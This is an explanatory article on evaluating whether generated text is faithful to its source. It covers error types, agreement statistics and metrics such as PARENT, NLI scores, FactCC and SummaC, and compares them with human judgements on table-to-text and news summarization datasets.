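# Measuring whether generated text is faithful to its source: automatic metrics, language-model judges and human raters

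## What faithfulness means and how agreement between judgements is measured

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that turn an input into text, for example by summarising a news article or writing a weather report from a table of measurements. Most such programs are now neural language models, which write fluently but sometimes add things that the input does not contain. A generated text is *faithful* when its source, the table, record or document it was generated from, supports every statement in it. Researchers measure faithfulness with automatic metrics, large language models prompted to act as judges, and human raters. These judgements often differ, and the size of the difference depends a good deal on the statistic used to measure it.

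### Faithful and true

*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to stick to their input, gives a medical example. One row of a patient table lists age 45, male, persistent cough, pneumonia and antibiotics. A program turns the row into "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given amoxicillin." Doctors commonly prescribe the antibiotic amoxicillin for pneumonia, so the sentence may well be true, but it is unfaithful because the record does not name the drug. The sentence would be faithful if its last word were "antibiotics".

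*Factuality* is truth in the real world, whether or not the source mentions it. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that puts eleven labelled datasets into one format, deliberately excludes factuality. It counts a text as consistent only if all its factual information agrees with the source, regardless of what is true in the world. This is a practical choice, because deciding what is true in general depends on a person's knowledge and beliefs, while anyone can check a sentence against the source.

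Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) disagree with this and, in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, instead measure the real-world accuracy of computer-written basketball reports. Their data might record that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home but not where. A report that places the game in Memphis goes beyond the data but is nearly always right, and they think a good report should make such inferences. They also point out that checking against the data becomes almost impossible once a system draws on the whole internet. Their argument is persuasive for sports reports but much less so for patient records, where a reader who sees "amoxicillin" will assume that somebody wrote it down.

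Much of the literature calls unfaithful content "hallucination", but the term is too loosely defined for measurement. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that everyone should name the reference world, such as a document or reality, against which an output is wrong before claiming to have found a hallucination.

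### Contradictions, additions and omissions

An *intrinsic error* contradicts the source. An *extrinsic error* is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a short article about the US regulator approving the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary has the regulator rejecting the vaccine, the error is intrinsic. If it adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, the error is extrinsic, even though the addition is true.

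The terms go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which defines them slightly differently. There, an error is intrinsic if the model built it from material in the source, and extrinsic if the material came from elsewhere. One summary in the paper calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm the claim, so the paper classes the error as intrinsic. A rater using the later definition could reasonably call it extrinsic, because failing to confirm a claim is weaker than contradicting it. Comparing counts of the two types across studies therefore requires some care.

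Omitting information is different from inventing it. The sentence that Duong and colleagues mark as faithful drops the word "persistent" from the description of the man's cough, but nobody would call that an invention. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) describes the difference in terms of logic: a text contains a hallucination when it does not follow from the input, and an omission when the input does not follow from the text. A text can be free of hallucination by this definition and still convey nothing, as with "x is Italian or not", which follows from any input.

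Whether a measure should count omissions depends on the task. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, check for both omissions and additions because the task in their datasets is to put every input fact into words. Where a system has to select facts, they advise checking only for additions, or checking for both against the selected facts alone. Thomson and Reiter's group make the same point, noting that a 300-word text cannot include 1,000 data points. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of errors, counts an omission only when the task requires a complete account. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, a survey of summarization, include "omitting" in their definition of unfaithfulness, even though a summary has to leave out much of its source. Under the narrower definition, a text can be unfaithful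 only because of what it states.

### Metrics, model judges and human raters

An automatic metric uses a formula or a trained model to turn a text into a number. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, which is a human-written output for the same source. Suppose the reference is the antibiotics sentence. The amoxicillin sentence matches it in 11 of 12 words and 10 of 11 word pairs, so it scores very high despite being unfaithful. "Antibiotics are the treatment for this man of 45, whose pneumonia causes coughing" is faithful but shares only 3 of its 13 words with the reference. Counting overlap with the source instead avoids depending on one person's wording, and "amoxicillin" then has no match in the record. However, this method can still miss errors where the right words are in the wrong places. In one pair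 from *TRUE*, Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums on them, according to the source, but the paraphrase swaps the two men.

Entailment metrics are designed to measure support directly. They use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The source is the premise, the generated text is the hypothesis, and the probability of implication is the faithfulness score. Dušek and Kasner give the example of a pub called Blue Spice. The data give its type and riverside location, and the text adds that you can bring your kids. Their model gives implication a probability of only 0.11, so the text fails. It also gives contradiction a probability of 0.72, although nothing in the data rules out children, so NLI labels look like a poor way to tell intrinsic from extrinsic errors.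 Question-answering metrics are less direct. One model writes questions about the text, another answers them from the source, and the score reflects how well the answers match. For the amoxicillin sentence, a question might be "What is the patient given?", and the answer from the record would be "antibiotics".

A model judge is a large language model that evaluates text by following a written instruction instead of a formula. In pointwise judgement, it rates a single text, either with a yes or no or on a scale. In pairwise judgement, it compares two texts for the same source and picks the more faithful one or declares a tie. A pairwise win doesn't show how faithful the winner is, since both texts may be unfaithful. Lamsiyah and colleagues list the usual complaints that these judges are expensive, that their reasoning is opaque, and that their verdicts can change with the prompt or between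 runs.

Human raters can also give yes-or-no labels, score texts on a scale, or compare two texts. In span annotation, they mark the exact words that are wrong and name the kind of error. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark each summary this way and told them to ignore other aspects of its quality. Spans carry the most information, but they are hard to compare because, as Thomson and colleagues show, two annotators can mark the same mistake differently. If a report credits Lou Williams with another player's 30 points and six rebounds, one annotator may mark the name and another may mark both numbers. Comparing scale ratings with yes-or-no labels requires a cut-off. For SummEval, a collection of news summaries with ratings from 1 to 5, *TRUE* accepts a summary as consistent only if every expert gave it a 5. This is one form of the strict rule that a single unsupported statement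 makes the whole text unfaithful.

### Correlation

When both judgements are numbers, the usual measure of their match is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's looks at every pair of texts, counts the pairs that both judgements put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D), and divides the difference by the number of pairs:

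$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A common variant, τ-b, adjusts the denominator for ties, which are frequent when a judge has only five scores to choose from. If one score always rises with the other but along a curve, Spearman and Kendall both give 1 and Pearson gives less. But rank coefficients penalize a metric for swapping two systems that are almost equally good. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives this as the reason the yearly competition for translation metrics switched in 2014 to Pearson for comparing systems.

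### Agreement on labels

For labels such as "faithful" and "unfaithful", the simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of texts on which two judgements match. It misleads badly when one label is much more common. If 90 of 100 texts are faithful, a judge that always answers "faithful" without reading anything has 90% raw agreement with the correct labels.

Balanced accuracy exposes this judge. It takes the share of faithful texts that the judge labels correctly, and the share of unfaithful texts that the judge labels correctly, and averages the two:

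$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{90}{90}+\frac{0}{10}\right) = 50\%$$

That is what a coin toss would achieve. Cohen's kappa gets to a similar verdict by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two judges assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. The judge that always answers "faithful" is compared with correct labels that are "faithful" 90% of the time, so $p_e = 1.0 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. Since $p_o$ is also 0.9, kappa is 0.

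Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between raters on the same texts, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if all the labels were shuffled among the texts. Alpha handles any number of raters and allows missing ratings. It can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the lazy judge, alpha is about −0.05.

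A judge who does read the texts might catch 8 of the 10 unfaithful ones and wrongly flag 10 of the 90 faithful ones. Raw agreement is then 88%, lower than for the judge who read nothing, while balanced accuracy is 84% and kappa is 0.51. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report a similar real case in which two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 model responses, 8.3% of which contained one. One judge had higher raw accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the other had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). In their simulations, selecting a judge by balanced accuracy found the best one for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy.

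The trouble with kappa is that it depends on the share of unfaithful texts as well as on the judge's error rates. If half the texts are unfaithful and the careful judge's error rates stay the same, kappa rises from 0.51 to 0.69. This is why the literature gives conflicting advice. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) prefers kappa to accuracy for unbalanced labels because it penalises the lazy judge. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for unbalanced labels because it can be very low even when raters nearly always agree. Both reasons are arithmetically correct. Across the datasets in *TRUE*, the share of consistent texts runs from 10% to 82%, so kappas from different datasets are not comparable.

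The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large for strong model judges as well. On MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose between chatbot answers, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports raw agreement of 0.849 but a kappa of 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reporting several measures is therefore sensible. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), for example, gives alpha for the whole group of judges, kappa for each pair, and raw agreement.

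Balanced accuracy does not change with the proportion of faithful texts, but it requires treating one set of labels as the truth. Collot and colleagues consider kappa the wrong tool for choosing a judge because there is no point in correcting for chance when the true labels are known. In work on faithfulness, the "true" labels are usually another person's judgements. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that human raters often agree poorly on faithfulness, and that expert and crowd-worker ratings in SummEval did not correlate.

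### Ranking systems and judging single texts

All these statistics can be applied to single texts or to averages over whole systems, and the two can give completely different results. For example, two judges might label ten texts from each of three systems.

| System | Faithful, according to judge 1 | Faithful, according to judge 2 | Texts on which the judges differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 |
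| B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The two judges' averages match for every system, so all three correlation coefficients between those averages are exactly 1. Yet the judges disagree on 18 of the 30 texts, including every text from system C, because they mark different texts as unfaithful. Either judge could be used to find the best system, but someone removing unfaithful texts before a doctor reads them would remove very different texts depending on which judge they used.

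The example is extreme, but Collot and colleagues give a formula for why averages are so forgiving. Let a judge flag a share TPR of the unfaithful texts and a share FPR of the faithful ones. If two systems differ by $\Delta x$ in their true rate of unfaithful texts, the judge will report a difference of

$$\Delta y = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\Delta x$$

Suppose that 10% of one system's texts and 30% of another's are unfaithful, and that a judge flags 70% of unfaithful texts and 30% of faithful ones. The judge will flag 34% of the first system's texts and 42% of the second's. It gets 30% of texts wrong and both figures are far from the true rates, but it ranks the systems correctly. This ranking is reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, because a judge that is more lenient towards one system's style can reverse the order.

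Real metrics show the same pattern. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds across earlier studies that metrics agree with human judgements better on systems than on single texts. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) measured a correlation of only 0.31 between ROUGE and human ratings of single answers to questions. Even the higher correlations for systems may overstate how well a metric performs, since they often include pairs of systems that anyone could tell apart. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested ROUGE on only those pairs with the small score differences that are common in practice, and its best estimate of the correlation with human judgement was near 0.

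There are also several ways to compute a correlation below the system level. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish pooling all texts, correlating across systems for each source and then averaging, and correlating across sources for each system and then averaging. They call only the last of these "item level", while others use the term for any comparison of single texts. Combining these three methods and system averages with each of the three coefficients gives twelve measures. On SummEval, each of the twelve produced a different ranking of the paper's 32 metrics.

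*TRUE* reports the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) instead of correlation. ROC AUC measures how well a metric separates individual faithful texts from unfaithful ones, without requiring a cut-off score. It equals the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

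## Descriptions of tables: PARENT and entailment scores against human ratings

Tables are the easiest sources to check a text against, because they are short and each fact has its own cell. Most of the tests use three English collections. WikiBio pairs fact boxes from Wikipedia biographies with the articles' opening sentences. WebNLG pairs small sets of facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, with texts that crowd workers wrote from them. In E2E, crowd workers described restaurants and pubs from a few attributes such as area and price range.

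### Why BLEU fails on tables

Wikipedia editors didn't write the WikiBio sentences from the fact boxes, so the sentences contain whatever the editors thought worth mentioning. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, asked three crowd workers per table whether the reference text contained only what a reader could infer from the table. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained more. The workers agreed with each other only fairly well (a kappa of 0.30), because they had different ideas about what one can reasonably infer.

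BLEU treats such a reference as the ideal answer. One table in the paper describes the drummer Michael Dahlquist, who was born in Seattle, Washington, and died in Skokie, Illinois. The reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the table does not mention. Three possible outputs all give his name, his dates and the words "was a drummer", and differ only in how they end.

| Ending | Supported by the table | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
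|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | No | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Nothing further | Yes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU scores the sentence with the invented band highest, because it shares more of its wording with the reference. ROUGE ranks the most informative faithful sentence last. PARENT, the metric that Dhingra and colleagues propose, ranks the sentences correctly.

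Divergent references also seem to harm the systems themselves. In *A comprehensive study on factual consistency in LLMs for data-to-text generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2025) found that language models typically write less consistent texts when references diverge from the data.

### How PARENT works

PARENT stands for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table", where an n-gram is a sequence of *n* words. The first step is to estimate the probability $w(g)$ that the table entails an n-gram $g$. The simpler of two methods just looks up the words:

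$$w(g) = \frac{\text{number of words in } g \text{ that occur in the table}}{n}$$

PARENT's word-overlap method scores an n-gram by the fraction of its words that appear in the table, including column and row names. If the table contains "Seattle" and "Washington" but none of the other words below, "Seattle Washington" gets 1, "from Seattle" gets 0.5 and "Grateful Dead" gets 0. This is a loose sense of "entailed", since the method ignores the meaning of the words in combination. The other method uses training pairs to estimate how likely a word is to appear in the text given each word in the table. It takes the highest of these probabilities for each word of the n-gram, then calculates their geometric mean.

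The second step is precision, the share of the generated text $G$ that is correct. Let $c_G(g)$ be the number of times $g$ occurs in the text, and $p(g)$ the share of those occurrences that the reference $R$ matches. A match earns full credit, and everything else earns $w(g)$:

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G} c_G(g)\,\big[p(g) + (1-p(g))\,w(g)\big]}{\sum_{g \in G} c_G(g)}$$

The overall precision $E_p$ is the geometric mean of the values for *n* from 1 to 4.

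PARENT would therefore count "Silkworm" as correct if a system wrote it, even though the table does not support it. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a system is very unlikely to produce the same extra fact as the reference. That was reasonable in 2019, but a current language model was probably trained on Dahlquist's Wikipedia article and may well name his band from its training data, which PARENT would count as correct.

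Recall has two parts. The first measures how much of the reference the text covers, but weights each n-gram by $w(g)$ so that unsupported words like "Silkworm" drop out:

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g \in R} \min\big(c_G(g),c_R(g)\big)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g \in R} c_R(g)\,w(g)}$$

The geometric mean over *n* again gives a single value, $E_r(R)$. The second part measures how much of the table the text covers. For each of the $K$ cell values $r_k$, it finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the text (LCS) and divides by the length of the value:

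$$E_r(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{LCS}(r_k, G)}{|r_k|}$$

A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 combines the two parts, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\,E_r(T)^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{PARENT} = \frac{2\,E_p\,E_r}{E_p+E_r}$$

Without human ratings to tune $\lambda$, Dhingra and colleagues set $1-\lambda$ to the reference's own recall of the table. A reference that covers little of the table therefore gets little weight. On WikiBio, $\lambda$ averages 0.6. A system's score is the mean of the scores of all its texts.

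PARENT's recall terms make it penalise omissions as well as additions, so a short text can be faithful and still score badly. Li and colleagues describe PARENT-T, a variant that computes recall against the table alone. Duong and colleagues report only the recall part as a measure of faithfulness, which is an odd choice because adding an invented fact to a text cannot lower its recall.

### The test on WikiBio

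About 500 crowd workers made 8,800 comparisons between pairs of texts for 1,100 tables. The texts were the references and the outputs of 16 models. Dhingra and colleagues used a statistical method for paired comparisons to turn the workers' choices into one score per model. They then computed Pearson correlations between these scores and each metric, once for four very different models and once for 13 settings of the same neural model.

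| Metric | Four different models | 13 settings of one model | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU with the table as an extra reference | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| PARENT (learned word associations) | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| PARENT (word lookup) | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

ROUGE correlates negatively with the human ratings, so anyone who tuned this model by ROUGE would tend to pick the worse settings. PARENT does much better because it uses the table. Its mean correlation falls from 0.838 to 0.328 without the table part of recall, and to 0.168 without $w(g)$.

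I would not read 0.838 as agreement about faithfulness, though.

Workers had instructions to weigh naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together, so the figure measures agreement with overall preference. Four models are also very few for a correlation. The workers did notice the problem with the references, since they scored them lower (0.20) than the best neural model (0.40).

PARENT does much less well on single pairs of texts. It matched the worker's choice about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for a coin toss. Noise in the human choices may explain some of the shortfall, because only one worker judged each pair.

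PARENT's advantage also shrinks when people write the references from the data, as they did for WebNLG. WebNLG has separate human ratings of meaning for nine systems. PARENT's learned version correlates with these ratings at 0.877 and BLEU at 0.775, but CIDEr, another overlap metric that doesn't use the data, reaches 0.860.

### The NLI score

Dušek and Kasner do without references altogether. Their method first turns each fact into a sentence with a template, so that the area "riverside" becomes "Blue Spice is located in the riverside." If an attribute has no template of its own, a generic one produces "The area of Blue Spice is riverside." An off-the-shelf NLI model then makes two kinds of check:

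1. To find omissions, it takes the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis.
2. To find additions, it swaps the roles and takes all the facts together as the premise.

A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three NLI labels. The text is labelled "OK" only if every check passes, and its numerical score is the lowest entailment probability among the checks.

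This minimum can understate a text's faithfulness. The text about bringing your kids to Blue Spice gets a final score of 0.04 instead of 0.11 because it also fails to mention that Blue Spice is a pub. The second check alone is a better measure of faithfulness.

For WebNLG, Dušek and Kasner compared the method with crowd ratings of 2,230 texts on a scale from 1 to 3, counting an average of 2.5 or more as correct. The method's labels matched the human labels for 77.5% of the texts, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the ratings. Earlier work on the same ratings had found correlations of 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, an overlap metric with looser word matching. The NLI score was no better than the best overlap metric, but it needed no references.

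The crowd ratings for E2E were unreliable and exaggerated the number of errors, so the NLI method was compared instead with a hand-written script that searches for phrases expressing each attribute. The two agreed on 93.3% of 13,230 texts, or 87.4% when the NLI method used only the generic template. The NLI method's accuracy depends heavily on predictable wording. On smaller sets with expert labels, it was right on 97.8% of 400 system outputs but only 70.0% of 200 human-written descriptions. The script was right on 88.5% of those descriptions.

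Dušek and Kasner also checked 100 disagreements from each collection by hand. On WebNLG, they judged the crowd right in 51 cases and their own metric right in 42. The other 7 were unclear, or both were wrong. One rejected text correctly placed a university in the state of Alba, but its average rating of 2.33 fell just below the cut-off. Raters also marked down accurate texts that were clumsy. On E2E, the script was right in 34 cases and the metric in 45. The script had missed, for example, that "for all the family" means "family-friendly".

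If the raters were wrong in 42% of all the WebNLG disagreements, the metric's accuracy would rise from 77.5% to about 87%. This estimate is probably too high, because the check did not cover texts on which the metric and the raters agreed, and both could be wrong there.

### Blue Spice by hand

Suppose a table lists the name Blue Spice, the area "riverside" and "family-friendly: no". A system writes "Blue Spice is a family-friendly restaurant by the riverside." The reference is "Blue Spice is a restaurant by the riverside that is not family-friendly." The table doesn't support "restaurant" in either sentence, but the system's more serious error is leaving out "not". A faithful alternative would be "Blue Spice, on the riverside, is not family-friendly."

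| Measure | Unfaithful text | Faithful text |
|---|---|---|
| Words found in the reference | 9 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Word pairs found in the reference | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| PARENT precision (word lookup) | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Word overlap gives a higher score to the text that gets the fact backwards. PARENT does not correct this, because "family-friendly" is the name of an attribute and so counts as part of the table. It gives half credit to each of the word pairs "a family-friendly" and "family-friendly restaurant", which raises the unfaithful text's score for pairs from 6 of 8 to 7 of 8. Recall against the table is two thirds for both texts, since neither contains the word "no".

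The NLI method starts from "Blue Spice is located in the riverside. Blue Spice is not family-friendly." A competent model should detect that the unfaithful text contradicts the second sentence. In the other direction, it should also detect that the text does not imply that Blue Spice is not family-friendly. The generic template would make this harder because its sentence, "The family-friendly of Blue Spice is no", is barely grammatical.

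The same attribute can cause false alarms. When a text described a restaurant that was not family-friendly as "adult only", the NLI model flagged an addition. E2E's conventions allow the phrase, but the model's label was defensible because a place can be unsuitable for families without banning children.

### Arithmetic, comparisons and context

Both methods are poorly suited to texts that draw conclusions from a table. If one team has 12 wins and another has 9, a good report might say that the first won three more games. "Three" is not in the table, so PARENT's word lookup gives it no more credit than the incorrect "four". An NLI model might distinguish the two, but it would have to do the subtraction without any explicit calculation. Dhingra and colleagues leave complex inferences outside the scope of their metric, and the short E2E and WebNLG inputs hardly test such inferences.

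Comparisons across rows are harder still, because checking that a player scored the most points requires every player's total. The NLI method joins all the facts into one premise, but its model, RoBERTa, accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A basketball game with 1,000 data points would not fit. Dušek and Kasner leave to future work both long texts and tasks where the system chooses which facts to report.

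Another problem is that $w(g)$ does not account for which attribute a value belongs to. The phrases "born in Skokie, Illinois" and "born in Seattle, Washington" get the same $w(g)$ for Dahlquist, although he died in Skokie. Templates can prevent this error because they keep each value with its attribute, but they introduce other errors. One template that the method extracted from WebNLG produced "René Goscinny was French people." Another stated that English was one of the languages of *Aenir*, a book, and the model then rejected "aenir is written in english". Inaccurate templates contributed to 22 of the 100 WebNLG disagreements. Entailment models trained on tables, such as TAPEX, read the table directly and need no templates.

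### Newer tests

Language models have since weakened the case for using human-written references, even on WebNLG. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers rated texts from 1 to 7 on whether they contained only information from the input. The original human-written WebNLG texts averaged 5.05, while those from a system that used GPT-4 averaged 5.82. A metric that treats the human texts as ideal could therefore penalise a system for being more faithful. BLEU's ranking of systems matched the human rankings for grammar and fluency better than those for accuracy.

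Overlap metrics remain weak even when they compare the output directly with the data. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, tested 29 methods this way against human ratings of 100 WebNLG texts and 100 texts from a new collection. On the new texts, which included outputs from systems built on large language models, BLEU's correlation with the ratings was at most 0.40. BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings, did best, at 0.73. On the WebNLG texts, the best result was 0.64, from three language models judging together.

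Neither study includes PARENT or the NLI score, but *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) retests the NLI score, mostly on texts from older systems. It separates the score's two directions and uses the check for additions as a precision score. On one set of WebNLG texts with human precision ratings, this score has a Spearman correlation of 0.73, against 0.81 for GPT-5.1 with a prompt and 0.89 for the paper's best trained checker. On single texts from the 2020 WebNLG competition, the three are nearly equal, at 0.62, 0.62 and 0.64 respectively, even though the NLI method dates from 2020 and needs no training on the task.

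The metrics remain weak at detecting added facts. On E2E, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues measured how well each method reproduced the crowd's labels, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The NLI score reached an F1 of 77.5% for texts with missing facts but only 31.8% for texts with added ones, though no other method they tried did better on additions. The human labels may explain this low result more than the metrics do, because the raters barely agreed on which restaurant descriptions contained something that was not in the data (Krippendorff's alpha for "added" was 0.104).

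## News summaries: word overlap, entailment and question answering against human labels

News articles are much longer than fact tables, and a summary can combine two true statements into a false one. Nearly all the test material comes from two English collections. CNN/Daily Mail pairs articles with highlights that editors wrote, largely in the articles' own words. XSum pairs BBC articles with their opening sentences, so a system trained on it learns to write a single sentence mostly in its own words. Metrics behave quite differently on the two collections. The main tests date from 2019 to 2024, and most use summaries by systems older than today's large language models.

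### Unsupported words in XSum summaries

Maynez and colleagues took 500 XSum articles and five summaries of each, four by neural systems and one by the BBC. After two pilot rounds, three annotators marked the unsupported words in each summary. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three had marked at least one word in common. Even by this lenient count, 73% to 79% of each system's summaries were unfaithful. The BBC's summaries were unfaithful 77% of the time, because journalists often put background into the opening sentence that the rest of the article does not repeat. Most of the errors were extrinsic, meaning that they added information absent from the article. In the best system's summaries, over 90% of the unsupported content was also false.

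The study then compared several metrics with these labels. ROUGE-1 is the version of ROUGE that counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity between embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which a language model represents each word in its context. For each word $s$ of the summary $S$, it finds the most similar word $r$ in the reference $R$, then takes the average:

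$$\text{BERTScore} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max_{r \in R}\cos(s,r)$$

A common version also does this in the other direction and combines the two results. Because "car" and "vehicle" nearly match, the method can recognize paraphrases, but "2015" and "2016" may nearly match too, so it can miss a wrong year.

| Metric | Compares the summary with | Spearman correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
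| ROUGE-1 | Reference | 0.197 |
| ROUGE-2 | Reference | 0.162 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.190 |
| Question answering | Article | 0.044 |
| Entailment | Article | 0.431 |

Unfaithful references make ROUGE and BERTScore less reliable here, as they did BLEU on WikiBio. Entailment did far better, even though its model was trained only on pairs of single sentences. Maynez and colleagues also used entailment scores to choose among the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. They warn that the score is easy to game, since an article always entails its own first sentence.

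The question-answering score failed partly because its questions repeated the summaries' mistakes. One summary says a coal mine in South Yorkshire has collapsed, and the question model generated the question "What type of mine has collapsed?" The question presupposes the collapse, so the answer "coal" matches the article whether or not the mine collapsed.

*FEQA* (2020) found the opposite ranking. Its own question-answering metric correlated best with human faithfulness scores on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and entailment had no significant correlation in most cases. The two studies used different component models and different summaries, so their results don't establish which kind of metric is better. *FEQA* also found that every metric did much worse on XSum.

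### FactCC: learning from artificial errors

Ordinary NLI training data contains few of the mistakes that summarization systems make, and human labels are expensive. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, therefore manufactured the mistakes. Their program does the following:

1. It picks a random sentence from a CNN/Daily Mail article. It keeps this sentence as a consistent example, along with a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back.
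2. It damages copies of these sentences by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". Replacement names and numbers come from the same article, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".
3. It repeats or deletes a few words at random, to imitate the clumsiness of generated text.

FactCC is a copy of BERT, a small language model, trained on about a million examples, half of them inconsistent, to judge whether a sentence is consistent with the whole article. On 503 real summary sentences that the researchers labelled, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same model trained on standard NLI data reached 52%, barely better than guessing.

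The method works only if the artificial errors resemble real ones. Goyal and Durrett (2021) found that they do not resemble the real errors on XSum, in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. This fits the annotation study, because most XSum errors bring in outside material, while FactCC's swaps only rearrange what is in the article. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's own mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to produce by rule.

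The consistent examples are also too easy. Each is a single source sentence or a close paraphrase of one, so FactCC is never trained on a faithful sentence that draws on several parts of an article.

### SummaC and AlignScore: splitting the texts

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed the poor record of NLI models on the length of the input. In their example, a four-sentence article supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third. An NLI model that reads both texts whole gives entailment a probability of 0.91. SummaC instead gives the model one article sentence and one summary sentence at a time, and collects the entailment probabilities in a matrix:

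| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that article sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, then

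$$\text{SummaC-ZS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij} = \frac{0.98+0.99+0.04}{3} = 0.67$$

The matrix shows which sentence lacks support, but the average partly hides it. Under the strict rule, the lowest value (0.04) would be the better score, because a summary with nine perfectly supported sentences and one invented sentence would still average about 0.9.

A single maximum is also sensitive to one mistaken probability. The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the values in each column, counting how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges. It then turns the counts into a score using 50 weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. This version is somewhat more accurate, but its low scores are harder to trace to a particular sentence.

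Splitting matters less than the example suggests, because better training data improved accuracy as much. With an NLI model trained only on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, splitting raised SummaC-ZS's average balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking collection, accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting. Splitting also has a drawback, because a summary sentence that combines two article sentences may not follow from either alone.

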